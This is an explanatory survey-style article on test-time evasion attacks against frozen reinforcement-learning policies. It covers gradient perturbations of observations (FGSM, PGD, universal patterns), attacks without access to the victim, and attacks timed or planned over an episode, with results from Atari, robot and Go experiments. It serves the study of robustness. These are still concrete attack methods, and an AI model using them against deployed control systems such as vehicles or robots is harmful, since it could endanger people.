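# Test-time evasion attacks on trained reinforcement-learning policies, and how they differ from training-time attacks

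## Policies, the control loop and the two moments of attack

A test-time evasion attack on a reinforcement-learning policy makes a trained system act badly by changing what it encounters in use, without changing its parameters. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. This training produces a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, which today is usually a neural network. A training-time attack, or poisoning attack, corrupts the experience from which the agent learns, so the agent learns a different policy.

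Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) demonstrated an early evasion attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They altered the screen image before it reached a neural-network policy that was good at Pong, the Atari table-tennis game. The change was too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record, but it made the policy miss the ball and lose the point. The attack did not change the policy's weights or the ball's path.

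### States, returns and a two-state example

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). In *The Faults in Our π*s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) define an MDP as the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the reward for each transition, and the transition probabilities, also known as the dynamics. At each step the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

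A policy, written π, can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability π(a|s) for each action a in state s. The return is what the agent collects over an episode:

$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π from there on. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s, even if π would have chosen another action, and follows π afterwards. Attackers use the difference between the Q-values of two actions, which is how much expected return the agent loses by taking the worse action once and then following π.

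A toy MDP illustrates this, and later calculations use it too. Every episode starts in state S, the environment is deterministic, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | STOP | 10 | episode ends |
| S | QUIT | 0 | episode ends |
| S | ON | 2 | state T |
| T | GOOD | 5 | episode ends |
| T | BAD | −20 | episode ends |

We can find the best policy by working backwards with the Bellman optimality equation, $V^*(s) = \max_a E[r + \gamma V^*(s')]$, where s′ is the next state. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) explains that under an optimal policy, the value of a state equals the expected return of the best action there. In T the better action is GOOD, so T is worth 5. In S, STOP is worth 10, QUIT is worth 0, and ON followed by GOOD is worth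 2 + 5 = 7, so the best policy stops at once and earns 10. The only other possible episode, ON followed by BAD, earns 2 − 20 = −18.

The Q-value of ON is 7 if the agent then plays GOOD in T, but −18 if it plays BAD. The best policy never visits T, although it still has to specify an action there. An agent that has settled on STOP gathers little further experience of T, and in a larger problem its policy may well be less reliable in such rarely visited states.

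Larger problems cannot be solved by working backwards. Demontis and colleagues put backgammon at about 10^20 states, and driving usually has infinitely many. Learning algorithms therefore approximate a solution, using neural networks to generalise to states the agent has never seen. Two of these algorithms appear often in research on attacks. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate Q-values, and its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the action probabilities directly, making several updates from each batch of experience and favouring actions that turned out better than expected.

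### Validate, then freeze

A policy's parameters change throughout training, but developers often freeze them for deployment, and the result is called a frozen policy. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes validating a model and then freezing it as standard practice in safety-critical systems, because retraining could introduce untested faults.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. A learned system goes through safety assurance before anyone relies on it. Its designer may train an update on data recorded in service, but every new version has to go through assurance again. A learning system has no final version to examine, and the FAA treats such systems as a research topic for now.

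According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) first proposed an AI framework that covered supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow. EASA (2026) has since drafted technical guidance that includes reinforcement learning, and took comments on it until August 2026.

Freezing a policy both hinders and helps an attacker. While a frozen version is in service, an attacker cannot poison it, because nothing it encounters changes it. But any weakness the attacker finds will keep working, because the policy cannot learn from its losses. Validation helps less than one might hope, because testers mostly sample the conditions they expect, while an attacker searches for those that make the policy fail. If the designer collects data in service for the next version, an attacker can try to poison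 that data.

### Once round the control loop

A self-driving car's sensors turn the true state of the road into an observation. The two can differ even without an attack, because of noise or because a truck blocks the view. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard model for this, the partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only an observation whose probability depends on the true state. An attacker who blinds a camera with a laser, or alters its images before they reach the network, as in the Pong case, makes the observation less accurate without changing the road, so the policy responds to false information.

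The policy turns the observation into an action, and the actuators (here the steering and brakes) carry it out. An attacker who controls an actuator can replace the action or add to it, so the car does something else even though the network's output is sensible.

Next the environment responds, according to its dynamics. An attacker at this point changes the environment, for instance the grip of the road surface or the position of obstacles, while the sensors and actuators still work correctly. Behzadan and Munir cite their own earlier experiment, in which they manipulated the path of a car driven by a reinforcement-learning policy only by rearranging obstacles on the road, step by step.

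Other agents are formally part of the environment too, but they deserve separate mention because this kind of access is so easy to get. Anybody may walk down a street, for example. The access is limited, though, because a pedestrian can change what a car's camera records only through physically possible behaviour, as Gleave and colleagues point out, and cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can place orders that show up in a rival's data feed but cannot alter a third party's orders there.

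The loop also returns a reward, which matters far more in training than afterwards. Behzadan and Munir note that if a car's reward depends on its GPS-measured distance to the destination, an attacker who spoofs the GPS signal can teach the car wrong routes. DQN also stores past transitions in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it, so an intruder who can edit that memory can change what the agent learns. A frozen policy uses neither the reward nor the replay memory, so falsifying the reward does not change its next action unless the designer has made the reward an input to the policy.

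An attacker who can overwrite the policy's parameters can install any policy, without using any of the other routes. Evasion leaves the parameters unchanged, so this attack is not evasion. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies control of the parameters as "model poisoning". But an attacker can overwrite parameters long after training has ended, so the attack is awkward to place in any scheme that classifies attacks by when they happen.

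### Evasion and poisoning

The terms "poisoning" and "evasion" come from the security of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues divided attacks on machine learning into those at training time and those at test time. Older papers call these "causative" and "exploratory" attacks, but "poisoning" and "evasion" became the usual names.

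Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from 2013, state the evasion problem as an optimisation. The classifier computes a score g(x) for each sample x and flags the sample as malicious unless the score is below zero. Starting from a malicious sample $x^0$, the attacker looks for the x that makes g(x) as small as possible, subject to

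$d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$

where d measures how far the sample has moved. The limit stands for the attacker's effort, or for the need to keep the message intact: a spam email that no longer advertises anything has got past the filter to no purpose. Work on reinforcement learning has the same idea in the perturbation budget, often written ε. The attacker may change test data only, and the training data are off limits.

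Such a search produces an adversarial example. NIST defines this in terms suited to classifiers, as a modified sample that resembles the original but changes the prediction. Gleave and colleagues use a wider definition from Ian Goodfellow and coauthors, which includes any input an attacker "intentionally designed" to make the model err. The wider definition suits reinforcement learning better, because an opponent who lies down in a strange position may cause the victim to fail without making a small edit to anything.

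The first test-time attacks on deep reinforcement learning appeared in early 2017, from Behzadan and Munir and from Huang and colleagues. The distinction between evasion and poisoning carried over fairly easily. An evasion attack leaves the learned policy and stored experience unchanged, while a poisoning attack changes what the agent learns from. In the toy MDP, a poisoner makes the learner settle on something other than STOP. Under evasion, the policy still prescribes STOP in S, but the attacker makes the episode go differently. Once the attacker is gone, the poisoned agent keeps making its mistake, while the agent that faced evasion goes back to stopping and earning 10.

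The distinction between training-time and test-time attacks depends only on the victim's training, so an attacker who spends weeks training their own network beforehand is still carrying out an evasion attack. Copying a policy by watching it in use also happens at test time, and Demontis and colleagues class it as a privacy violation. Copying does not make the victim perform worse, so it matters here only as preparation for an attack that does.

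Unlike a classifier's label, a policy's action helps determine what the agent encounters next, so the effects of a mistake can continue after it. The natural measure of harm is lost return, and a single wrong action may lose none of the return or nearly all of it. Behzadan and Munir add two difficulties for the defender. In supervised learning, a shift in the training data is a warning sign of poisoning, but an agent that explores routinely shifts its own training data. Many trained policies also keep some randomness in their actions, so an odd action is not necessarily a sign of interference.

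### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows the victim's parameters and can calculate how the network's output responds to a change in each input. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a white-box setting in which the attacker has access to the policy network. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022), Casper, Killian and colleagues let an attacking agent observe the victim's internal state at every timestep. The agent outperformed black-box controls both early in training and in the long run. Few real attackers will have this much access. Biggio and Roli defend the assumption as a worst case that puts an upper bound on the damage, although strictly the bound holds only if the attacker uses the best possible method.

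An attacker with grey-box access can query the network on chosen inputs but cannot see its weights. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) give their attacker this access in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, and note that attackers have it whenever they can run a copy of the victim, as with a commercial or open-source Go program. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the victim's actions. Gleave and colleagues let their attacker see an unlimited number of these actions, but no weights or activations.

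Other authors use the same three words differently, which makes their results confusing to compare. Under NIST's definition, a black-box attacker can query the model. Demontis and colleagues call an attack grey-box if the attacker has partial knowledge and black-box only if the attacker has none. In Huang and colleagues' work, a black-box attacker lacks the victim's network but has the training environment and, in one variant, the training algorithm and its settings. This attacker trains a substitute policy, computes a perturbation against it, and relies on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one network to fool another trained for the same task.

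Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker has zero knowledge. Someone attacking an image classifier knows what it is meant to recognise, and so knows roughly what its training data looked like. In reinforcement learning, the attacker can know even more, because if the victim policy was trained in a public simulator, the attacker can download the same one.

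## Perturbing a single observation

The simplest evasion attack alters each observation just before it reaches the policy. An attacker with white-box access can compute the alteration with the same calculus used to train the network. The training algorithm calculates how the loss, a measure of the network's error, changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

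### From a gradient to a wrong action

A loss compares the network's output with a correct answer. Someone attacking an image classifier can use the true label, but video game frames aren't labelled with the best move. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the victim plays well and treated its preferred action as the correct one. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing policies, still describes the attack in these terms.

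If a* is the victim's most probable action for observation x, the loss is

$J(x) = -\log \pi(a^*|x)$

It is close to zero when the policy is almost certain of a*, and grows as that probability falls. The attacker computes the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which contains one number for each pixel: how fast the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and coauthors devised for image classifiers, keeps only the signs of these numbers:

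$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$

The attacker shifts each pixel by ε, up or down, whichever makes a* less likely. The victim receives the perturbed frame x̃ and acts on it, the game continues from its true state, and the attacker does the same with the next frame.

A linear function shows why small changes to an observation can change a policy's action. Suppose a policy sees four pixels, x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5), and computes g(x) = w·x with weights w = (3, −1, 2, −4). It chooses action B if g is positive and action A otherwise. Here g = 1.5 − 0.6 + 0.8 − 2.0 = −0.3, so it chooses A. With ε = 0.05, the attacker adds 0.05 to the first and third pixels, whose weights are positive, and subtracts 0.05 from the other two. This raises g by 0.05 × (3 + 1 + 2 + 4) = 0.5, to 0.2, and the policy switches to B. Adding 0.05 to all four pixels would leave g unchanged because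 the weights sum to zero.

The effect grows with the size of the input. The Atari policies that Huang and colleagues attacked take in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If a linear function's weights are all about the same size, the small changes FGSM makes shift its output by an amount proportional to 28,224. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so they typically shift the output in proportion to only the square root, 168. Deep networks aren't linear, but Huang and colleagues point out that they often behave like linear functions over large regions, so the approximation holds for small changes.

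Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared random noise with FGSM perturbations on a Pong policy. Random noise did little harm at intensities up to 0.02 and ruined the policy's play at about 0.05. FGSM, which they tested at 0.001 and 0.005, succeeded at much lower intensities.

Attacking a DQN with FGSM takes one extra step. The DQN's policy gives probability 1 to the action with the highest Q-value, and a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes which action that is. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero for almost every input, so it doesn't show FGSM which way to change the pixels. Huang and colleagues turn the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{Q_i} / \sum_j e^{Q_j}$. Suppose a DQN sees state S of the toy MDP as an image and correctly estimates its Q-values as 10 for STOP, 7 for ON and 0 for QUIT. The softmax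 probabilities are about 0.953, 0.047 and 0.00004. Any pixel that affects the gap between the Q-values of STOP and ON now affects the loss. The attacker uses these probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

### Three ways to limit the change

The original FGSM limits the largest change to any one pixel. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the Euclidean length of the whole change and the sum of its absolute values. To make the budgets comparable, they set each one to the size, under that measure, of a change of ε to all d input values. The last column shows the result for the four-pixel example, where d = 4 and ε = 0.05.

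| Norm | Limit | Best change to a linear function | Rise in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (ℓ∞) | no value moves by more than ε | move every value by ε | 0.50 |
| Euclidean (ℓ2) | length at most ε√d | move each value in proportion to its gradient | 0.55 |
| Sum (ℓ1) | absolute changes total at most εd | spend everything on the most influential values | 0.80 |

In their experiments, attacks under the sum norm did the most damage for a given ε. This is mostly expected, because any change that satisfies the maximum-norm limit also satisfies the other two, so the sum norm gives the attacker more options. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the sum limit is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In one Pong frame, the attack used this to draw a fake ball below the real one.

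Researchers now tend to choose the norm based on the type of task. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark library of attacks and defences, uses the maximum norm for policies that pick from a list of actions and the Euclidean norm for policies with continuous actions, such as joint torques. Neither norm measures whether an attacker could physically produce the perturbation.

### The experiments of early 2017

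Huang and colleagues attacked policies for the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). The last two learn action probabilities directly. TRPO is a forerunner of PPO, and A3C trains the policy alongside a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of each state. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three of the best. Each reported return is an average over ten rollouts, or complete plays of the game.

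With ε = 0.001 under the maximum norm, returns fell by half or more in many of these combinations. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, but DQN's were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The tiny budget makes the result striking but also limits what it shows about real attackers. Rounding to 8 bits, in steps of 1/255 (about 0.004), erases a change this small, so the attacker would have to alter the values after rounding, close to the network's input. Later work mostly overcame this limitation with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the result back whenever it leaves the budget. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), ten PGD steps with a budget of 1/255 lowered a DQN's average Pong score from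 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst possible. In Freeway, the same attack lowered the score from 34 to 0.

A few weeks before Huang and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tried adversarial examples on a DQN that was learning Pong. They mainly studied an attack on the learning process, but they first checked whether the network could be fooled. They took snapshots of it during training, drew 100 random observations from its replay memory, and tried to make each snapshot select a randomly chosen wrong action. They used FGSM and the Jacobian-based saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which changes only the few inputs that most influence the output. JSMA succeeded every time, while FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations of further training.

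These are counts of changed decisions on isolated frames, whereas Huang and colleagues measured lost return. A wrong move in Pong while the ball is far away may not reduce the return.

### Attacking without the victim's network

An attacker without access to the victim's network can compute the gradient on a substitute network and rely on the attack transferring to the victim. Huang and colleagues tested every pairing of substitute and victim among their best policies, including pairs trained with the same algorithm and pairs trained with different ones.

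The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less. They did the most damage with direct access, less when transferred within one algorithm, and least when transferred between algorithms. But even transfer between algorithms lowered returns significantly in most games, particularly with larger budgets. Under the sum norm, it was nearly as effective as direct access for most combinations of game and algorithm. A plausible reason is that changes like the fake ball alter something any competent Pong player must track, while the effect of a faint pattern across the whole screen depends more on the particular network.

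Behzadan and Munir found that more than 70% of their perturbations also worked on a second DQN. That network had a similar architecture and had learned from the same stored experience, so this was an easy case for transfer.

Both experiments gave the attacker extensive access, to the training environment in one and to the victim's own experience in the other. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes an attack that starts from the victim's behaviour instead. The attacker trains a substitute to imitate the victim's choices and uses the substitute to compute perturbations.

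An attacker who can query the victim can also estimate the gradient by finite differences, changing each input slightly in turn and measuring how the output changes. The naive version of this takes more than 28,000 queries per frame on an Atari policy.

### Choosing what to aim for

An attacker using FGSM on a policy tries to make the best action unlikely, but the calculation ignores which action the victim takes instead. In state S of the toy MDP, an attacker who prevents the agent from choosing STOP may get ON, which lowers the return by 3 points, or QUIT, which lowers it by 10. A classifier's attacker seldom faces this problem, because usually no wrong label is worse than all the others.

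Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, therefore aim for the action with the lowest Q-value. The attacker minimises $-\log \pi(a_w|x)$, where $a_w$ is that worst action, so its probability goes up. They also add a check. The attacker tries several step lengths along the gradient, sees which action each altered observation would produce, and keeps the one whose action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. In the toy MDP, this attacker aims for QUIT. (Leading the agent through ON to BAD would cost 28, but that takes a second intervention in T, and so a plan.)

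The attacker needs accurate Q-values as well as the policy. With a DQN, access to the policy includes access to the Q-values, since they are the network's outputs.

Pattanaik and colleagues compared the attacks on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Their gradient attack did the most damage, followed by a method that uses no gradient and instead tries random perturbations and keeps the worst according to the Q-values. Both beat the attack of Huang and colleagues. A few random tries cover much of the space in these problems, because the cart's state consists of four numbers and the car's of two, but random search would not work with 28,224 pixels.

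When actions are continuous, the attacker cannot pick the worst one from a list, so Pattanaik and colleagues move the observation in whatever direction lowers the critic's Q-value. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* corrects a mistake in this method. The original evaluates the victim's action as if the altered observation were real, although the environment continues from the true state. (The paper's term for a decision process with this split is a state-adversarial MDP.) The corrected attack evaluates the action in the true state and was more successful. One of the attacks in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps the critic's observation fixed and changes only the policy's.

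The same argument counts against an easier method, which alters the observation so that the critic assigns it a lower value. If an altered image makes an obstacle appear closer than it is, the estimated value falls, but the car brakes, which may be the right action.

PPO normally learns state values and no Q-function, so its critic can't rate individual actions. But because the victim is frozen, an attacker can record its states, actions and rewards as it plays and learn its Q-function from them. The 2020 paper calls this the Robust Sarsa attack, after Sarsa, an established method for learning Q-values from experience. "Robust" refers to a penalty on Q-estimates that change sharply when the action changes slightly, since such estimates would steer the attack in the wrong direction.

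The same paper's maximal action difference (MAD) attack does without values. The attacker looks for the permitted observation that shifts the victim's action distribution as far as possible. If the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and fixed covariance Σ, this means maximising

$(\mu(x)-\mu(\tilde{x}))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu(x)-\mu(\tilde{x}))$

This quantity has its minimum, zero, at x̃ = x. Its gradient is also zero there, so the attacker has to add some noise to x before following the gradient.

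A theorem in the paper gives MAD some support by showing that the victim's loss of value is at most a constant times the largest shift in its action distribution. But the constant is $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward, or nearly 20,000 times that reward when γ = 0.99. And although a tiny enough shift guarantees a small loss, a large shift may also cause only a small loss. In the toy MDP, switching from STOP to ON is as large a shift as switching from STOP to QUIT, but causes less than a third of the loss.

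The paper tested these attacks on PPO policies for three simulated walking bodies. The perturbations had small maximum-norm budgets on normalised inputs, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two. The figures are average returns over 50 episodes. The critic attack here is the easier method, which lowers the estimated value of the altered observation.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
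|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | nothing about the policy | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic | the critic network | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
| MAD | the policy network | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | the policy network, plus recorded play with rewards | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |

The Walker2d policy appeared robust under the first three attacks, but Robust Sarsa cut its return by 80%. A policy that withstands a gradient attack with one objective may still fail against an attack with another.

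### One perturbation for every frame

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each observation. Tekgul and Marchal (2021) argue in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that many such attacks are too slow for real use. An Atari game shows 60 frames a second, so the attacker has about 16 milliseconds per frame.

Their own timings on Pong only partly support the objection. An attack that averages gradients over the start of each episode took five to seven seconds, which is far too slow, but FGSM took 1.3 to 2.1 milliseconds, well within the limit. The main difficulty with FGSM is that the policy's input is a stack of four frames. The attacker needs the whole stack to compute the gradient, and by then the agent has already stored the earlier frames unaltered, so the attacker would have to rewrite the agent's memory to apply the perturbation.

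Tekgul and Marchal avoid both problems with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every observation the victim receives. The attacker copies the victim's network, records one episode and keeps the states in which the choice of action matters most. The attacker then checks each of these states in turn. If the current pattern doesn't change the action, the attacker finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to the pattern and trims the result to the budget. The search ends when the pattern changes the action in 95% of the recorded states.

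In Pong, this preparation took between 11 seconds and a little over two minutes. Adding the finished pattern to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds.

The experiments covered Pong, Breakout and Freeway, each with a DQN, a PPO and an actor-critic policy, and scores were averaged over ten episodes. At ε = 0.01, the universal patterns destroyed the victim's performance in every case except PPO on Freeway. The DQN's Pong score fell from 21 to −21 with a separate pattern for each frame of the stack, and to −19.8 with the same pattern on all four. Its Freeway score fell from 34 to 2.1 and 4.0 respectively, while FGSM reduced it to 0. The attacker therefore gives up a little strength but no longer needs to write to the victim's memory.

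An experiment by Kos and Song helps explain why a fixed pattern can work. They computed an FGSM perturbation only on every tenth frame of Pong. The attack had little effect when they left the nine frames in between clean, but when they reused the perturbation on those frames, it worked as well as computing a new one every time. A perturbation evidently doesn't have to fit its frame exactly, at least in a game whose screen changes so little from one frame to the next.

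An attacker can also use universal patterns to steer the victim toward a particular action. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes one such method, CopyCAT, which Hussenot and coauthors published in 2020. The attacker prepares one pattern for each action, chosen to make that action as probable as possible across a set of recorded observations. At test time, the attacker adds the pattern for the desired action to the victim's observation.

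### Newer gradient attacks

The basic attacks have hardly changed since 2017, and those in *RoAd-RL* are still FGSM, PGD and JSMA. Newer methods also use gradients, but they distribute the perturbation budget differently.

FGSM changes every input by the same amount, even though some inputs matter far more than others. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan et al., 2025) presents STAR, which keeps FGSM's signs but trains a second network to set the size of the change for each input. STAR trains this network on the return that the victim loses over time, an idea it borrows from attacks that plan ahead. On a simulated Aliengo four-legged robot, with the same budget for every attack, random noise lowered the reward by 1.5%, FGSM by 13%, PGD with 20 steps by 26% and STAR by 34%.

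A single altered frame has only a limited influence on an agent with a memory, such as DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and acts on an internal state that it updates with each new frame. In *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker prepares before the attack by computing 600 ordinary perturbations, each of which lowers the critic's estimate of value, and extracting the 32 patterns that best summarise them. During the attack, the attacker applies a new mixture of these patterns to each frame, smoothing it over time so that the perturbation changes gradually.

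On a simulated walking task, this attack lowered DreamerV3's reward by 26%, compared with 23% for a universal perturbation and only 2% for MAD. When Wang and colleagues followed the same critic's gradient without smoothing or restricting it to the 32 patterns, the reward fell by 13%. With 32 random patterns, it fell by 7%. The choice of patterns therefore accounts for much of the effect. Smoothing made the attack less conspicuous but no stronger, since the reward fell by 27% without smoothing.

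CIVA alters an observation to lower its estimated value. In 2020, an attack with the same objective had almost no effect on the Walker2d policy. Wang and colleagues argue that lowering the estimated value indirectly leads to bad actions. It did in their tests, but they used only one type of agent and ran five episodes per attack.

Frame-by-frame attacks can also work against agents with memory. In Wang and colleagues' Pong experiments, MAD, which treats each frame separately, cut DreamerV3's score from 21 to 7. The universal perturbation cut it only to 18, and CIVA cut it to 3. All three attacks had a budget of 24/255, which is 24 times what PGD used to drive a DQN's score to −21. DreamerV3 looks much harder to fool, but the comparison is loose because Wang and colleagues left the first 200 steps of each episode unattacked and their agent sees the game in colour and at a lower resolution.

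## Attacks planned over a whole episode

When a policy takes a wrong action, it changes the state it will face next, whereas a classifier that mislabels an image doesn't affect the next image. An attacker can exploit this by saving perturbations for moments when a mistake would do serious harm, or by choosing mistakes that lead the agent into worse states later. Most of the attacks in the previous section do neither, because they treat every frame as a separate problem.

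### Choosing the moment

Huang and colleagues perturbed every frame of a game. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) argued that attacking every frame makes detection more likely and wastes effort. In Pong, for example, a wrong move matters mainly when the ball is close to the paddle.

An episode of L steps offers $2^L$ choices of which frames to perturb, so Lin and colleagues didn't search for the best one. Their strategically-timed attack uses a rule of thumb: perturb a frame only if the victim strongly prefers one action to another. They measure this preference as

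$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s)$

The attacker perturbs a frame whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β, so a higher β means fewer perturbed frames. For a DQN, the probabilities again come from the softmax function. In each chosen frame, the attacker looks for a perturbation of at most about 0.007 per pixel that makes the victim take its least preferred action.

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C policies in five Atari games. On average, perturbing 25% of the frames lowered the reward as much as perturbing all of them.

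The rule uses the victim's confidence as a rough proxy for how much a wrong action would lose. In the toy MDP, a DQN with correct Q-values gives c = 0.95 in state S and almost exactly 1 in state T. By this measure the two states are about equally important, but the worst action loses 10 points in S and 25 in T. Since c can't exceed 1, it barely distinguishes a large loss from a much larger one. Confidence is an even less reliable proxy with an A3C policy, which may be confident about a choice that hardly matters.

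Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, let the attacker learn the timing instead. The victim policies balanced a pole on a cart and earned one point for every step the pole stayed up, up to 500. At each step, the attacker could do nothing, or give up one point to make the victim take the action with the lowest Q-value. When the episode ended, the attacker received the points the victim had missed. Behzadan and Hsu assumed that every perturbation would work, so the experiment tests only the timing of attacks.

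Three attackers each trained against a different policy, one learned with DQN, one with PPO and one with A2C (a close relative of A3C). The attackers lowered the victim's score by roughly 490 of its 500 points with only about seven to nine perturbations per episode, most of them in the first few steps.

Behzadan and Hsu say this contradicts an assumption by Lin and colleagues that the best moments to attack come near the end of an episode, but Lin and colleagues' rule picks out frames in which the victim has a strong preference, wherever they occur. The pole task also explains much of the result, because it rewards survival and ends at the first fall, so an early attack removes almost all of the reward. A DQN victim that loses 491 of 500 points survives for about nine steps, and its attacker perturbed seven of them, which left hardly any later steps to attack. Pong continues after a lost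 point, and decisive moments recur throughout the game.

The victim policies differed more under a tighter limit. With five perturbations, the DQN policy still lost 462.5 points, but the PPO policy lost only 268 and the A2C policy 224.

Timing matters in another way when the victim has a memory, as Dreamer-type agents do. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attacked four such agents on simulated control tasks and varied which frames were perturbed. The figures below are for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four, under an attack that lowers the critic's estimate of value. They are averaged over four tasks and over budgets from 0 to 0.12, and the highest possible score is 1.

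| Frames perturbed | Score |
|---|---|
| All, with random noise | 0.91 |
| All | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.68 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.74 |
| Every second frame | 0.68 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.89 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.94 |

Attacking every second frame still did considerable harm, but attacking every fourth did little more harm than random noise. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that clean frames correct the agent's memory if enough of them arrive between perturbed ones.

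They also attribute the greater harm of first-half attacks to memory, arguing that early errors persist in the agent's internal state. This is plausible, but an agent without memory could show the same pattern. If an early attack makes it fall, it starts the second half on the ground, whereas an attack that begins halfway through doesn't affect the points already earned. The experiment included no memoryless agent, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

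### Luring the agent to a chosen state

In Lin and colleagues' other attack, the enchanting attack, the attacker tries to bring the agent to a particular state, such as a collision with a certain obstacle. The attacker first works out which actions would lead there, as if it could choose the victim's actions directly. To do this, it uses a network that predicts future screens from the current screen and a sequence of actions. The network learns from recorded play and needs no information about the victim.

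The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, samples new sequences that resemble those, and repeats. The attacker then perturbs the current frame so that the victim takes the first action of the best sequence. After the victim acts, the attacker plans again from the new state, so one failed perturbation doesn't ruin the attack.

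Lin and colleagues generated targets at random to avoid choosing convenient ones. They let the victim play for a while, saved the game, took random actions and used the resulting screen as the target. Then they restored the saved game and launched the attack. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the network predicted the screen less accurately.

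The test measures control over the agent, not harm, because a random target may not be bad for the agent. It counts an attempt as successful if the final screen is close enough to the target in pixel distance, so an attempt can pass even when a small but important object, such as an enemy, is in the wrong place.

### The worst case for a frozen policy

Both of these attacks take shortcuts, and neither is guaranteed to be the strongest possible. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* defines the strongest attack exactly. Its state-adversarial MDP is an ordinary MDP plus a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the victim when the true state is s. This set is the most general form of the perturbation budget. It could contain every image within ε of the true one, or every position within the error of a GPS receiver.

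The attacker is a function ν that picks an observation ν(s) from B(s). The victim chooses its action from π(a|ν(s)), but the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state s. For a fixed policy π, the value under the strongest attacker satisfies

$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')]$

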